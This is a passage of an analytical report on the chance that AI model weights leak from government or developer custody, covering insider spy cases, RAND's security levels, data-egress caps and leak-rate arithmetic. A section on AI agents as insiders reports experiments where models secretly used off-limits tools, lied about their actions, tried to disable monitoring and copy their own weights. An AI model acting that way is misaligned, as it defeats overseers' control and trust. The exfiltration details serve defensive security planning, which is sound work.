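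The newest major reform is continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every several years, and now uses automated checks of records, such as arrests and debts, to find problems in between. This may improve decisions about whom to trust, but it does not stop a trusted person from copying a file. It could have helped in Snowden's case, because the CIA entered its warning about him in a shared database about three weeks after the NSA had checked it. It would probably have done little about Teixeira, whose superiors already knew he was reading intelligence he did not need and would have learned nothing more from arrest or credit records.

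The NSA shows some signs of improvement. No removal of a collection as large as Martin's seems to have become public since his arrest in August 2016. The known cases since then are smaller. Reality Winner, a contractor, printed a single report in 2017, and records of who had printed it helped investigators find her within weeks. Jareh Dalke, an employee, took a few documents in 2022 and tried to sell them to an undercover FBI agent.

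Snowden, Pho and Martin all removed substantial collections in the ten years before Martin's arrest. If such removals still happened at an average of three per decade, the chance of seeing none in the next ten years would be only about 5 percent. This suggests that the rate fell, but the calculation overstates the evidence. Agencies usually reform after an exceptionally bad period, and the following years are likely to be better even if the reforms do nothing. Someone who started after the reforms could also still be taking files, as Martin did for two decades before anyone stopped him.

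## How stealing model weights differs, and how AI companies have fared

Most of the recorded spies, leakers and hackers took documents or hacking tools, so their cases are an uncertain guide to whether model weights would leak. Weights are much larger, and far fewer people need to handle them, which makes some unusual defences possible. The AI companies' security record also matters, because developers usually keep a copy of any model a government holds.

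### Size, equipment and loss of value

| | Documents | Exploits | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | Up to a few megabytes each | Megabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes |
| People who need to open the file | Everyone who reads it | Developers and operators | A few engineers and administrators |
| Usefulness of a part | High, since most pages make sense alone | Moderate, since one tool can work without the rest | Low for a small part, uncertain for a large one |
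| Equipment needed to use it | None | An ordinary computer | Servers with high-end AI chips |
| Loss of value | Often slow | Sudden, once users install a fix | Gradual, as newer models overtake it |

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 for anyone to download, is about one terabyte. Moonshot used half a byte for most weights in a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, which is about 600 gigabytes.

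Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. Copying it to a pocket drive at 200 megabytes a second takes less than an hour and a half. Size is therefore a serious obstacle to a remote hacker but a minor one to an insider who can connect a drive. Organisations have lost control of more data than this. The CIA's upper estimate for Schulte's theft was 34 terabytes, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes.

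A thief may not need the whole file. RAND noted that a model can still perform well with each weight cut to four bits. Many large models also consist partly of separate sections, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. RAND thought that as little as a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It advised custodians to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. This assumption is deliberately cautious, and the file for a model like Kimi K2 Thinking can be shrunk much less because its developer has already cut most weights to four bits.

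A government or a well-funded company could easily buy or rent the hardware to run a one-terabyte model, which takes one or two servers with eight high-end chips each. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief might also need to know the model's design, which the weights do not always fully reveal.

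How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants. A company that hopes to compete with the developer gains little from a model two years behind. But Nevo was most worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, and a model that can help with a biological attack stays just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one.

### Capping the data that leaves

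Because weights are large, a custodian can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the building. If a connection can carry only a small fraction of the model in a year, nobody can send the whole model through it, however they broke in. Users can still get answers, because text is tiny by comparison.

RAND suggested a hardware limit on outgoing data of, for example, 5 percent of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. Sending the whole file would take 20 years, and sending a tenth of it would take two.

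The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought caps could prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on the number of users. If each user reads 2,000 words of answers on 250 days a year, at six bytes a word, 10,000 analysts would need 30 gigabytes a year, well within the cap. The 1.3 million people who have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, would need almost four terabytes.

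Compression could make a strict cap more practical. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that ordinary language compresses much better than weights do, so a custodian could compress the answers and lower the cap. It also proposes that the most capable models send only a few bits to a weaker model outside the protected area, which would write the full reply.

### Few people, few copies and encryption

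Giving even a small group access to the weights can be risky. In Nevo's example, a chief executive lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent confident that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

The 98 percent in this example is an illustration, not a measured rate. Among Americans with clearances, there is about one known new spy a year for every 2.8 million people. At that rate, a group of 50 would produce a spy once in 56,000 years. The real risk from people who can copy a frontier model almost certainly lies between these extremes. But with either number, halving the group roughly halves the expected number of leaks.

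Some of RAND's experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. For a system meant to stop insiders, RAND settled on at most 50 people who could work directly with the weights on an isolated network and at most 20 who could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new copy. The model exchanges that NSPM-11 calls for could work against these restrictions if agencies carry them out by installing the same model on many networks.

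Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by decrypting them only inside a sealed part of the chip, which runs approved code and releases nothing but the model's answers. Even the server's administrator should be unable to read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this method, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

Confidential computing still had gaps in March 2026, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers did not promise that the protection would withstand physical attacks. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against someone who can get into the machine room.

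An air-gapped site such as Los Alamos makes some of these defences easier, because it has no internet connection to cap and already has guards, locked rooms and cleared staff. But in the task force's design, anything too large for a capped connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Each upgrade at an isolated site is therefore likely to bring in drives big enough to hold a whole model, and staff have to account for every drive. Los Alamos has failed at this before. Hard drives went missing there in 2000, and in 2004 the lab reported the loss of disks that had never existed.

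The developer also cannot monitor an isolated copy. Anthropic told a court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, so only the government or its contractors could notice someone reading the weights. Two-person approval works equally well behind an air gap, and it matters more there because insiders are the main remaining threat.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

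| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login check and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever is easy | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders | A few central copies; software that stops even authorised users from copying the weights |
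| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or special tamper-proof devices; armed guards; nobody alone with the system |

The higher levels also call for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

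RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to get there. It did not think off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts agreed far more about the lower levels than about the higher ones. Their opinions on stopping the most capable states ranged from SL3 being enough to no system being a significant obstacle.

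Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Some measures, such as secure buildings and new chip designs, take years to prepare, so companies would have to start now. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, which has a clearance system and can draw on intelligence about foreign recruitment.

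Government custody could therefore help with one of the hardest parts of SL5, but it would not be enough. RAND's description of SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified intelligence. The NSA kept its documents on networks with this protection, and Snowden still removed them. SL5 would also have required a trusted colleague to be present whenever he accessed the system. Three years after his leak, the NSA had only partly introduced this rule.

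### What the companies say about their security

No leading developer seems to have publicly claimed to have reached SL5. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included two-person authorisation for access to weights and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. Their aims are close to SL3, except that Anthropic's policy at the time did not require them to stop sophisticated insiders. In its fuller report, Anthropic said it might change the measures as it learned more, or turn them off if a model proved not to need them. It may well have strengthened its security since.

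There is little outside evidence of how well AI companies protect their weights. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 task force said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which even SL2 forbids. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3, which is plausible but is one person's judgement.

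Federal agencies have inspectors general who publish some of the agencies' failures. AI companies have no equivalent and still "secure and police themselves", according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Comparing the two therefore means comparing audited weaknesses with the companies' own descriptions of their security, which probably makes the companies look better than they are.

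### Weights that leaked from AI developers

The two best-known leaks of weights both began with someone the developer had given a copy to. LLaMA leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it would share the model with researchers. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy stored the weights at reduced precision, which makes the file smaller, but press reports still described its performance as close to that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This supports RAND's warning that a smaller file can be enough for a thief.

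RAND counts at least one of these cases, and perhaps both, as a permanent leak of a leading model. An agency given weights would also be a recipient, so the cases are a warning about sharing copies. They are much weaker evidence of how often a classified laboratory would leak a copy, because Meta gave LLaMA to many researchers with little vetting and Mistral said it had distributed its model quite openly.

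No theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's own servers seems to have become public. This is somewhat reassuring, since a criminal or an activist would probably have sold or published stolen weights. But it is only weak evidence that foreign intelligence services haven't stolen any, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

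### Stolen designs

Developers have lost information about how they build models more often than they have lost the models themselves. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. A count of leaks based on company announcements would have missed the intrusion, which became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

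In May 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates its data centres. While copying them, he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google did not discover what he was doing until December 2023, about a year and a half after he began. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The NSA and the CIA each took about eleven months to learn of Snowden's and Schulte's thefts, so Ding's case gives little sign that a leading technology company detects insiders faster than an intelligence agency.

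Carelessness has exposed designs too. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public update.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ideas behind a model are harder to protect than its weights. A custodian can keep weights on a few servers, but ideas for training a model are in people's heads, messages and code, and an engineer can give one away in a conversation. These ideas are very valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights can also reveal some of a developer's methods, so a leak from a government copy could expose those methods as well as the model.

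A dispute in December 2026 concerned research results, which leak as easily as designs. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration reportedly asked them to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA disputed reports of such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei did not report any theft. A mathematical result may fit on a few pages, so a cap on outgoing data that protects the model would not protect its results.

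### Unauthorised use

Two incidents in 2026 involved people using a model without permission. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access through a contractor's system to Mythos Preview, a restricted model that is strong at hacking.

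As far as is publicly known, neither incident gave anyone the weights. Anthropic could close the accounts and cut off the contractor's access, but it could not have shut off a stolen copy. These incidents should therefore not count towards a leak rate for weights. The Mythos case still shows that a contractor can undo a developer's careful choice of users, and a contractor that hosted the weights could lose the weights themselves.

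### AI models as hackers

Historical leak rates come from a period when people did nearly all the hacking. Models such as Mythos may now make attacks faster and cheaper, though it is hard to tell by how much.

The danger has probably grown most for custodians that are slow to install fixes. Once a software maker announces a flaw, attackers don't have to find it themselves, and an AI model that can quickly write a working exploit leaves the custodian less time to install the fix. The civilian agency that CISA's testers broke into in 2023 had left a known flaw unpatched for three months. An isolated machine is in less danger, no matter how good the attacker's software is.

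AI also makes RAND's levels less distinct, because they assume that only well-funded states have the most advanced skills. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national security programme, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Defences that stop criminal groups today might not stop the same groups next year. Past leak rates for ordinary networks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless defenders use the same models to fix flaws faster.

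### AI agents as insiders

The government already uses some of these models, including Mythos Preview at the NSA, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that agencies should treat such models as possible insiders. Agents that staff create through GenAI.mil, for example, are allowed to work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data.

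Their evidence comes mainly from experiments, in which AI models have secretly tried to use off-limits tools, given false accounts of their actions, and tried to switch off monitoring and copy their own weights elsewhere. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that models may not behave this way in real use. The experiments show that these actions are possible, but not how often they would happen on a classified network.

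Mistakes may be the more common danger. An agent that moves files could accidentally put a copy of the weights in an unprotected place. Most of the insider incidents that the Energy Department recorded in 2017 were also unintentional.

The risk an AI agent poses to model weights depends mostly on its permissions. An agent that only answers questions has no need to open the weights file, while one that installs updates or makes backups might be able to read it. Thiergart and colleagues also class a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, and they expect defences against foreign states to cover much of that threat. A cap on outgoing data works equally well whether a person or a program sends the file. An air gap would also stop an agent without human help.

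AI agents' record as insiders is too short to estimate how often they misuse their access. An agency may also run thousands of copies of the same model. Snowden's colleagues did not share his plans, but if one agent misuses its access in a certain situation, the other copies would probably do the same. An update to the model could change the risk on every network that uses it.

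## Estimating the chance that a government-held copy leaks

Nobody has measured how often government-held weights leak, so an estimate has to combine a few known numbers with many guesses. Each input is measured (taken from a public record), judged (a guess informed by evidence), or illustrative (used only to show how the arithmetic works). Most are judged or illustrative, so the results are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting whether a particular copy will leak.

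### The event and the formula

The event to estimate is an unauthorised party getting a usable copy of the weights within T years, whether or not anyone finds out. Small changes to this definition can change the estimate a lot. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a prediction market question, counts only the complete weights of a very large model, or a version saved at least 70 percent of the way through training. That is a sensible test of whether a copy is usable. But it also requires an authoritative source to name a Russian culprit publicly, which excludes every theft that nobody notices.

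If leaks happen at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of at least one in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

where exp(−rT) is the chance of no leak at all. At 4 percent a year, P is 18 percent over five years. This is slightly less than five times 4 percent because some five-year periods would contain more than one leak.

The yearly leak rate may not be steady. If it starts at 2 percent and doubles each year, the chance of a leak within three years is 13 percent, compared with 6 percent if the rate stays at 2 percent. Better AI hacking tools could cause a rise like this on networks that are slow to install fixes.

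### How the reference class drives the answer

The most important choice is the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. In the past 25 years, the NSA and the CIA each had one known wholesale loss of hacking tools: the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers published and the CIA archives that Schulte took. Two losses at two agencies over 25 years give a rate of 4 percent per agency per year. Unlike the count of losses, the 25-year window is a judgement about how long the agencies have resembled today's.

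Two events are too few to establish a rate precisely. One common method uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about the rate. After k events in n years, the average estimate is (k + 0.5)/n, which here is 2.5/50, or 5 percent a year. Under this method, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 1 and 11 percent. At 5 percent a year, the chance of a leak within five years is 22 percent.

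The NSA and the CIA are in the class largely because they lost their tools, so these figures are biased upward. Suppose eight other custodians guarded similarly valuable files for the same 25 years with no known loss. The class then has 250 custodian-years, and the average rate falls to 1 percent. Counting Snowden's archive, which was about as large as a model's weights, raises the estimates, but the choice of custodians affects them more.

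| Reference class | Known losses | Average yearly rate | 90 percent range | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CIA, tools only | 2 | 5 percent | 1.1 to 11 percent | 22 percent |
| NSA and CIA, with Snowden's archive | 3 | 7 percent | 2.2 to 14 percent | 30 percent |
| Ten custodians, tools only | 2 | 1 percent | 0.2 to 2.2 percent | 5 percent |
| Ten custodians, with Snowden's archive | 3 | 1.4 percent | 0.4 to 2.8 percent | 7 percent |

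The class of ten is more defensible because it includes custodians for what they guard, whether or not they have leaked. However, the figure of eight is illustrative, and nobody seems to have published a list of comparable custodians. Britain's GCHQ and the three US nuclear weapons laboratories would be plausible members, but Los Alamos would count as having no known loss only because nobody has shown that the files Jessica Quintana took home in 2006 reached anyone else.

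The class of ten still misses thefts that nobody noticed, so the estimate needs a separate factor for them.

### Rates by route

A single leak rate would combine very different kinds of leak. An insider could copy the weights, hackers could break into the network from outside, attackers could get in through a supplier's software or staff, or employees could leave the file somewhere unprotected.

Splitting the 1 percent rate of known losses between these routes requires judgement. Schulte's theft is half of the known losses, so insiders get 0.5 percent. The best-sourced theory about the Shadow Brokers involves a careless operative, so mishandling gets half of the rest, 0.25 percent. Remote intrusion gets 0.15 percent and suppliers get 0.1 percent. An insider may have taken the Shadow Brokers' files too, in which case the share for insiders is too low.

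Expert opinion broadly fits this split. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and experts RAND interviewed generally agreed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to Cybersecurity Dive, experts in the survey expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of problems such as stolen weights. Such failures could help an intruder or an insider as well as cause an accident, so the finding supports giving mishandling a substantial share but doesn't determine how large that share should be.

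Four further judgements convert the rate for hacking tools into one for weights on an isolated government machine.

**File size and access.** *Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that a frontier model would take up 8 terabytes by the end of 2026. An insider could still copy that to drives in about 11 hours at 200 megabytes a second. Few employees could open the file, but Schulte and Williams both had that kind of access, so the insider rate falls only by half. Remote intruders face a larger obstacle, so their rate falls by 70%.

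Compression could make weights easier to steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has broken into a model's server and sends the weights out through the model's answers to fake accounts. This method mainly threatens commercial services, since outsiders can't open accounts on a classified network.

The intelligence agencies already kept most of their tools on separate networks, so the base rate includes much of the benefit of an air gap. A well-run air gap might still cut the remote rate to a fifth of the base rate and the supplier rate to half, but it doesn't reduce the insider rate. Outsiders can also sometimes get past it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described a $180 USB cable with a hidden wireless device that would let an attacker control any computer it was plugged into.

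AI may weaken the protection further. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that Mythos found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours during a test. Senator Mark Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The anonymous official Finley quoted was more cautious, saying that finding flaws so quickly did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The intelligence agencies took part in the test, so the model may well have had access that a foreign hacker would lack. The result is a good reason to expect the remote rate to rise, but not to treat an air gap as useless.

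**Attacker interest.** In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider said foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. *AI Security Priorities* describes how foreign states are also trying to recruit insiders and to place their own people in remote jobs under false identities. Doubling the rates of deliberate theft allows for this interest. A larger factor is hard to justify, because the NSA's and the CIA's tools were already among the world's most attractive targets.

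The known rate leaves out undetected thefts. Both agencies learned of their losses only when the stolen material was published, and a foreign intelligence service would avoid publishing what it stole. If a third of all thefts become known, the true rate is three times the known rate, but the share could easily be a half or a tenth.

| Route | Known losses per year | Size and access | Air gap | Attacker interest | Silent theft | Estimated leaks per year |
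|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.50 percent | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | × 3 | 1.50 percent |
| Mishandling | 0.25 percent | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 | 0.38 percent |
| Remote intrusion | 0.15 percent | × 0.3 | × 0.2 | × 2 | × 3 | 0.05 percent |
| Supplier | 0.10 percent | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 3 | 0.15 percent |
| Total | 1.00 percent | | | | | 2.1 percent |

The decimals are included only so readers can check the multiplication. The base rate could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, even if the class of ten is fair. If the factors for size, interest and silent theft could also each be wrong by a factor of two, and all the errors are independent, the total ranges from about 0.4 to 11 percent a year.

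Insiders account for almost three quarters of the estimated risk. Requiring two people to approve any copy would therefore protect such a site much more than better defences against remote hackers, unless the base rate used for remote intrusion is far too low.

### Comparing the custody arrangements

The other arrangements need different factors for the network and the people around it, all of them judged.

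In a vendor-run classified cloud, the insider rate could be about the same as on an isolated machine, because more people are involved but the vendor can automate more of their work. Mishandling is perhaps twice as likely, because updates and crash reports travel between the cloud and the vendor's offices. Supplier failures are perhaps four times as likely, because the vendor's systems may control who can administer the cloud.

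If a civilian agency received weights for testing and stored them on an ordinary network, remote intrusion would be the main danger. CISA's testers spent five months inside one such network, and hackers copied millions of files from OPM. A rate of remote theft 100 times that of an isolated machine would still be only about 5 percent a year.

| Route | Isolated government machine | Vendor-run classified cloud | Civilian agency's ordinary network |
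|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1.50 percent | 1.50 percent | 2.25 percent |
| Mishandling | 0.38 percent | 0.75 percent | 1.13 percent |
| Remote intrusion | 0.05 percent | 0.14 percent | 5.40 percent |
| Supplier | 0.15 percent | 0.60 percent | 1.50 percent |
| Total per year | 2.1 percent | 3.0 percent | 10.3 percent |
| Chance within three years | 6 percent | 9 percent | 27 percent |

The estimated difference in leak risk between the isolated machine and the vendor's cloud is well within the margin of error. A well-run cloud could easily be safer than a badly run laboratory. The difference between these two and an ordinary network is much more reliable, since only several large errors in the same direction would eliminate it.

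A test copy would also exist for less time. Executive Order 14409 provides for up to 30 days of access before a model's wider release. If an agency received the weights, kept them for 30 days and actually deleted them, the chance of a leak would be about 0.8 percent per model. If it tested twelve models a year this way, the chance of a leak would again be near 10 percent a year, and the agency could also lose a drive during each delivery or deletion.

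### The added risk of a second copy

A government copy normally adds to the leak risk from the developer's own copy. Suppose the developer's copy has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year and the government's has a 3 percent chance, the estimate for a vendor-run cloud. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, because no public record supports a precise one.

There is some reason to think it isn't much lower. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a recording device in an executive conference room and that some staff had raised concerns about security since before late 2022. A recording device can't copy weights, but its discovery suggests that someone took physical risks to spy on the company and got the device into the room.

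If the two copies leak independently, their rates add up. Over three years, the second copy raises the chance of a leak from 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9 percent, to 1 − exp(−0.24), or 21.3 percent, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. If five agencies each held a copy with the same 3 percent rate, the three-year chance of a leak from any copy would be 45 percent.

It is a strong assumption that the two copies leak independently, because both may depend on the same software and engineers. People also move between the developer and the government. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

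If failures that would expose both the developer's copy and the government's copy happen at a yearly rate s, the combined leak rate is the developer's rate plus the government's rate minus s. Subtracting s avoids counting the shared failures twice. If s is 1 percent, the chance of a leak within three years is 18.9 percent, compared with 21.3 percent with no shared failures.

Sharing can also increase the risk. To deliver the weights to the government, the developer must export them, write them to drives and give more people access, all of which could raise its own leak rate. A supplier that serves both the developer and the government also becomes a more valuable target. If these changes raised the developer's rate by one percentage point, the combined rate would return to 8 percent, the same as for two independent copies.

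| Arrangement | Combined yearly rate | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's copy only | 5 percent | 13.9 percent |
| Both copies, independent | 8 percent | 21.3 percent |
| Both copies, with shared failures at 1 percent a year | 7 percent | 18.9 percent |
| Both copies, independent, with the developer's rate raised to 6 percent | 9 percent | 23.7 percent |
| Government copy only | 3 percent | 8.6 percent |

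Government custody would lower the risk of a leak if the government had a lower leak rate than the developer and the developer gave up its copy. In the example, the three-year chance of a leak would fall from 13.9 to 8.6 percent. The weights could also leak during the transfer, but the move would still reduce the overall risk if the chance of that were below about 6 percent.

A developer could hardly do this with a model it sells, because it needs copies to serve its customers. It might be possible with a model too dangerous to release, but the developer would have to delete every backup and every version saved during training, since one forgotten copy would leave much of the original risk. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an additional, less secure copy.

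### What a year or two without a leak can show

Los Alamos received the weights of o3 in May 2025, and no leak of them has become public in the 19 months since. This is very weak evidence about the laboratory's leak rate.

If leaks occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is exp(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn reaches 3, so after n years without a leak, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 19 months without a leak, the limit is 1.9 leaks a year, which is higher than almost any rate that anyone seriously proposes.

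Los Alamos's 19 months without a leak hardly help distinguish a custodian with a 5 percent yearly leak rate from one with a 1 percent rate. The first would get through that period without a leak 92 percent of the time, and the second 98 percent of the time. Adding those 19 months to the 250 custodian-years in the larger reference class lowers the average rate from 1 percent to 0.99 percent.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the rule assumes that somebody would know about a leak. The CIA took 321 days to learn of Schulte's theft, and a thief who took o3 in 2026 may not have revealed it yet. To show that the yearly rate is below 3 percent, a custodian would need 100 copy-years without a leak and a reliable way to detect leaks. Fifty independent copies could accumulate 100 copy-years in two years, but making that many copies just to measure the leak rate would add far more risk than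 the estimate could justify.

The rule also applies to AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known leaks, of LLaMA and an early Mistral model, came from people the developers had given copies to. If, for illustration, five leading companies had each guarded valuable weights for three years by then, their average yearly rate of theft could still be as high as 20 percent. The record is therefore compatible with the 5 percent in the example.

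### Published forecasts of weight theft

Published forecasts cover theft from AI companies, and none seems to cover a copy held by a government. They are still a useful check on the developer's rate.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, workshop poll of 27 people, November 2024 | A state actor will "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 78 percent agreed, 7 percent disagreed |
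| Dean, workshop poll of 10 people, January 2025 | A group of 200 top AI researchers in a US government project will include at least one spy or coerced person | 51 percent |
| Manifold, May 2026 | One of four leading developers will announce a theft of its weights in a cyberattack before 2027 | 41 percent |
| Manifold | A government or another authoritative source will publicly blame a Russian actor for stealing weights before 2030 | 50 percent |
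| Metaculus, September 2026 | Confirmation before 2027 that the July 2026 Hugging Face incident led to the loss of OpenAI weights | 7 percent |

The 78 percent in Dean's first poll is a share of participants, not a probability of theft. If those who agreed thought a theft was 50 to 80 percent likely and had four companies in mind, each company's yearly theft rate would be about 3 to 8 percent, a range that includes the illustrative 5 percent. But people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most experts do, so the poll is modest support for that figure.

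The poll about spies concerned government projects. A 51 percent chance of at least one compromised person among 200 implies that about one in 280 is compromised, even after staff are selected to avoid this. If 20 people could copy the weights, there would be a 7 percent chance that at least one of them was compromised. That may be too pessimistic. If each known spy since 1990 had been active for five years, the share of compromised people among all those with clearances would be about 2,000 times lower than the poll implies. Foreign services would concentrate on top AI researchers, and the count of known spies is too low, but for the poll's estimate to be right, these two factors would have to account for that 2,000-fold difference.

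The smaller group also estimated a 47 percent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. Dean raised this estimate for the scenario, in which China steals a leading American model that year. The record of past breaches suggests lowering it instead, since Snowden's and Schulte's thefts each went undetected for most of a year.

The betting markets are weaker evidence. Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* stood at 41 percent with seven months left. Spread over four companies, this implies a yearly rate of about 23 percent each for announced thefts alone. That is implausibly high, given that no such theft had ever become public. Two traders, apparently both bots, argued for 18 and 25 percent. One pointed out that a hacker would have to succeed and take the weights rather than something else,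 and that the company would have to admit it. These were good reasons to bet against the market, but not to think that secret thefts are rare.

The question about Russia had attracted only three traders, so its 50 percent is barely more than a starting price. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* had 14 forecasters, but it covers one incident and also requires confirmation. The Hugging Face incident matters more as a warning about accidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, cited former officials who feared that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks. The estimates by route don't account separately for this risk.

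### Whether such numbers mislead

A sceptic could object that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement. Officials might quote 3 percent and leave out the range, and an analyst who wanted a different answer could get it by changing the reference class.

A more detailed model would not necessarily narrow the estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps and gives each a low, a most likely and a high probability. The eight steps from breaking in to removing the data have most likely values between 50 and 90 percent. If each value is the chance of passing that step after passing the earlier ones, the most likely values give an attack an 8 percent chance of getting the data out. The low values give 0.2 percent, and the high values give 47 percent. The true range is narrower, because the guesses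 would rarely all be too low or all be too high. Even so, the overall probability remains very uncertain, although each guess looks reasonable.

The objection to single figures is right, but officials who avoid numbers still have to make the judgement. An agency that accepts a copy is acting as if the benefit exceeds the added chance of a leak multiplied by the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that officials think a copy is worth $1 billion over three years and a leak would cost $20 billion. Accepting the copy then makes sense only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of a leak, and refusing it implies a belief that the added risk is higher.

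In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner recall a precedent for estimating such a risk openly. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Calculation could reduce his uncertainty because the problem was partly one of physics. Nobody can calculate whether an administrator will accept a bribe, which is a reason to use a wide range for the chance of a leak and check whether the decision changes within that range.

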